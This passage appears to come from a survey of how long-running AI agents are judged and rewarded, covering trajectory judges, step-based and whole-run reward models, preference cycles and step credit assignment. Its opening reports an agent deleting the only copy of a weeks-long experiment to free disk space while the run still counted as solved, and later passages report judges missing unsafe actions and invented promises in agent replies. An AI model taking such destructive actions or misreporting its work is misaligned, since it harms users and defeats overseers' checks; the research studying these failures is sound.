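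Many of these mistakes did no lasting harm because the agent later made up for them, but others were serious. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The run still counted as solved. Between 3 and 14 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which language model did the safety audit.

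A judge with the full record can still miss an action that makes a run unacceptable. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which evaluates judges of long computer tasks, found that a judge may detect that the requested output exists but overlook such an action.

Rahman and colleagues gave six leading language models the full record and asked each to find the first mistake or report that there was none. Any answer that named a step counted as a verdict that the run was faulty. The software test had 306 runs with a mistake and 294 without. The F1 score combines the share of faulty runs that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct:

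| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 42.8% |
| A judge that flags every run | 100% | 100% | 67.5% |

GPT-5.5 had the best F1 score of the six, but it barely beat flagging everything. On the terminal runs, the best judge also came close to that baseline, scoring 88.2% when flagging everything would score 85.7%. The judges beat the baseline by much more on the short biology runs, where GPT-5.5 scored 80.0% and flagging everything would score 54.3%. Newer models may do better, but these results are a strong reason to check a judge's false alarms as well as the faults it finds.

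Finding the exact step was harder. The best judge located the first mistake in 26.8% of the faulty software runs and 32.3% of the faulty terminal runs. Allowing an error of three steps either way raised the best software result to 48.7%.

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to write an assessment of each step. During part of the training, they scored it by multiplying its accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on wrong steps. If they had averaged the two, a model that called every step correct would have scored 50% without finding any mistakes.

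When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Choosing from the same attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% and 75.8%. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so Scout's advantage over Gemini there is about five tasks. Scout also raised success on the biology tasks from 50.1% to 53.2%, although its training included no biology runs.

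Step-by-step analysis seems useful, but this experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of Scout's special training. Training the same small model on whole-run verdicts alone would be a fairer comparison. Step labels have limits too. In half of the failed software runs, people couldn't identify a decisive first mistake, and 54% of the unsafe actions were labeled as correct steps.

### Step-based and whole-run scoring on the same work

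Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared step-based and whole-answer scoring in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained four reward models on the same base model and used each to choose among the same answers. Two gave only numbers, and two wrote out their reasoning. In each pair, one model judged every step and the other judged the whole answer.

When both models gave only scores, the step-based model did better than the whole-answer model in maths, and the two were about equal across 14 subjects, including law. The whole-answer model that wrote out its reasoning was the most reliable overall, but the step-based model that wrote out its reasoning was not competitive.

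Lee and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that small errors accumulate when every step has to pass. A checker that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, would accept a correct ten-step answer about 82% of the time, but a correct fifty-step answer only about 36% of the time. The second is that the written step-based model stopped at the first mistake, so it tended to reject answers in which a later step corrected that mistake.

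The other explanation is that the step-based model had worse training labels. Outside maths, a language model labelled the steps, whereas the researchers could label a whole answer by comparing its final result with the known one. Some of the whole-answer model's advantage may therefore come from better data. The experiment also didn't test plain sums. The step-based model that outputs a number scored each answer by its lowest step score, and using the mean, the product or the last score instead made little difference.

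Checking the steps can be much better than checking only the final result when that result doesn't reveal a fault. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted one fault at a time into correct runs. In some of the altered runs, the agent refunded the right amount without first checking whether the customer was eligible, so the final reply was the same as in the correct run.

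When a fault left the reply unchanged, a judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged the faulty runs just as often as the matching correct ones. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. When the same model saw all the steps and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on the faulty runs than on the matching correct ones. When it checked each step, the difference rose to 100 points. But when Mohammadi added four kinds of invented promise to the final reply, the step-checking judge always caught one kind and caught the other three in only one of 42 runs.

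More processing doesn't always make a judge more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on 931 runs by agents using phone apps. A simple judge was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a system that first scored every screenshot for relevance and used about twenty times as much text. That system scored screenshots to select evidence, not to rate the agent's actions, so the result is only indirect evidence about step-based scoring.

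### When three runs beat one another in a circle

A scalar model can't represent some rankings even if it reads every step perfectly. Suppose three people rank runs A, B and C:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each person's own ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when we combine the rankings. No set of scores can match a cycle, so a model that gives each trajectory one number cannot represent these results.

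Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds majority needs a margin of log 2, or about 0.69. The three margins would have to add up to 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08. But differences between scores always cancel around a circle:

[s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(A)] = 0

The best-fitting scores are therefore equal, and the model predicts an even chance for every pair.

One person's choices can produce such conflicts too, just as a group vote can. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a score can fit a set of choice probabilities exactly only if the score differences they require add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. One person's choices can fail this test if the person pays more attention to some comparisons than to others. Passing the test doesn't prove that the score is right, because a habit of choosing shorter answers can pass even when it conflicts with the person's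 considered judgement.

In June 2026, Dong and colleagues put numbers on the tradeoff described earlier, in which a richer representation separates more answers but can also expose cycles. They measure excess loss, which is how much worse a score predicts the votes than the true vote shares would. It has two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The representation leaves out some differences between answers, which causes the embedding loss. Even for the comparisons it does distinguish, there may be no score that agrees with all of them, and this causes the agreement cost.

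In the example, two yes-or-no features describe the three answers: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature can't tell A from C, so it must give them the same score even though C beats A. A model that uses both features can tell all three apart, but no score can fit the votes because they form a circle. For both models, the best prediction is 50% for every pair, and the excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison. That loss is all embedding loss in the one-feature model and all agreement cost in the two-feature model.

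Cycles alone can't explain why representations of intermediate size often did best in the tests. If a richer representation keeps every distinction made by a simpler one, a model using it can produce the same scores as the simpler model, so its best possible loss is no higher. A rise in total loss must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting or a restriction on the allowed scores.

### Comparing runs without giving each one a score

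A pairwise model can represent the circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one called the General Preference Model, which gives each answer a list of coordinates instead of a single score. In a simple version with two coordinates, the preference for P over Q is

xₚy_q − yₚx_q

A positive result means P wins, and swapping the two answers reverses the sign. If we space A, B and C evenly anticlockwise around a circle, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same amount. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such comparisons to train a language model without first reducing them to one score per answer.

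Even when a model can represent a cycle among three runs, the designer needs another rule for deciding which run to keep, such as choosing one at random. Whichever run the program chooses, a majority prefers one of the other two. A pairwise model is still useful if a fourth run loses to all three, because the program can rule that one out.

Pairwise comparison also takes more work. A scalar model needs 16 scores to rank 16 runs, while comparing every pair takes 120 judgements, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A scalar score may be a sensible compromise if cycles are rare, but the designer should first check the comparisons for cycles.

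### Finding the steps that mattered

A single score for a run gives little information about which steps contributed to it. For example, Wan and colleagues combine a whole-run score with an average of step scores, but training gives every step the same credit. If an agent makes ten pointless searches before a useful one, a good final score reinforces all eleven. Useful steps should appear more often in successful runs, but an agent may need a lot of experience to learn which steps are useful.

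*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compares agents that learned from step-by-step comparisons with agents that learned from how often their whole runs won. In a simulated moon landing, the step-based agents averaged a final return of 258, compared with 102 for the whole-run agents. On a hopping robot, the whole-run agents did better, with 2,564 against 2,114, but their results varied so much that the difference could be chance.

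In *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep the whole-run result and use step scores to adjust how much credit each step receives. They train agents to answer questions by searching for information. Before training, they build a map of the facts that connect each question to its answer. For instance, to find the birthplace of the director of *Inception*, an agent needs to find Christopher Nolan and then London. A discovery d links from the answer earns 2⁻ᵈ, so finding Nolan earns ½, and finding something further away, such as the film's genre, earns less.

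The method compares each step's score with the others in the same run and limits the result, a, to between −1 and 1. If A is the credit that the whole run earned relative to other attempts, the step receives

A + λ|A|a

where λ sets the influence of the step scores. With λ = ½, a successful run with A = 1 gives 1.5 to its best steps and 0.5 to its worst. A failed run with A = −1 gives −0.5 and −1.5. As long as λ is below 1, the step scores can change the size of the credit but can't turn a success into a failure or the reverse.

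Agents trained with this method did better on all four search tests than agents trained on whole-run results alone, for both model sizes that Liu and colleagues tried. The method still encourages pointless steps in a successful run, though less than useful ones. It also needs a known answer for each training question, so it would be hard to use for open-ended work such as writing a report.
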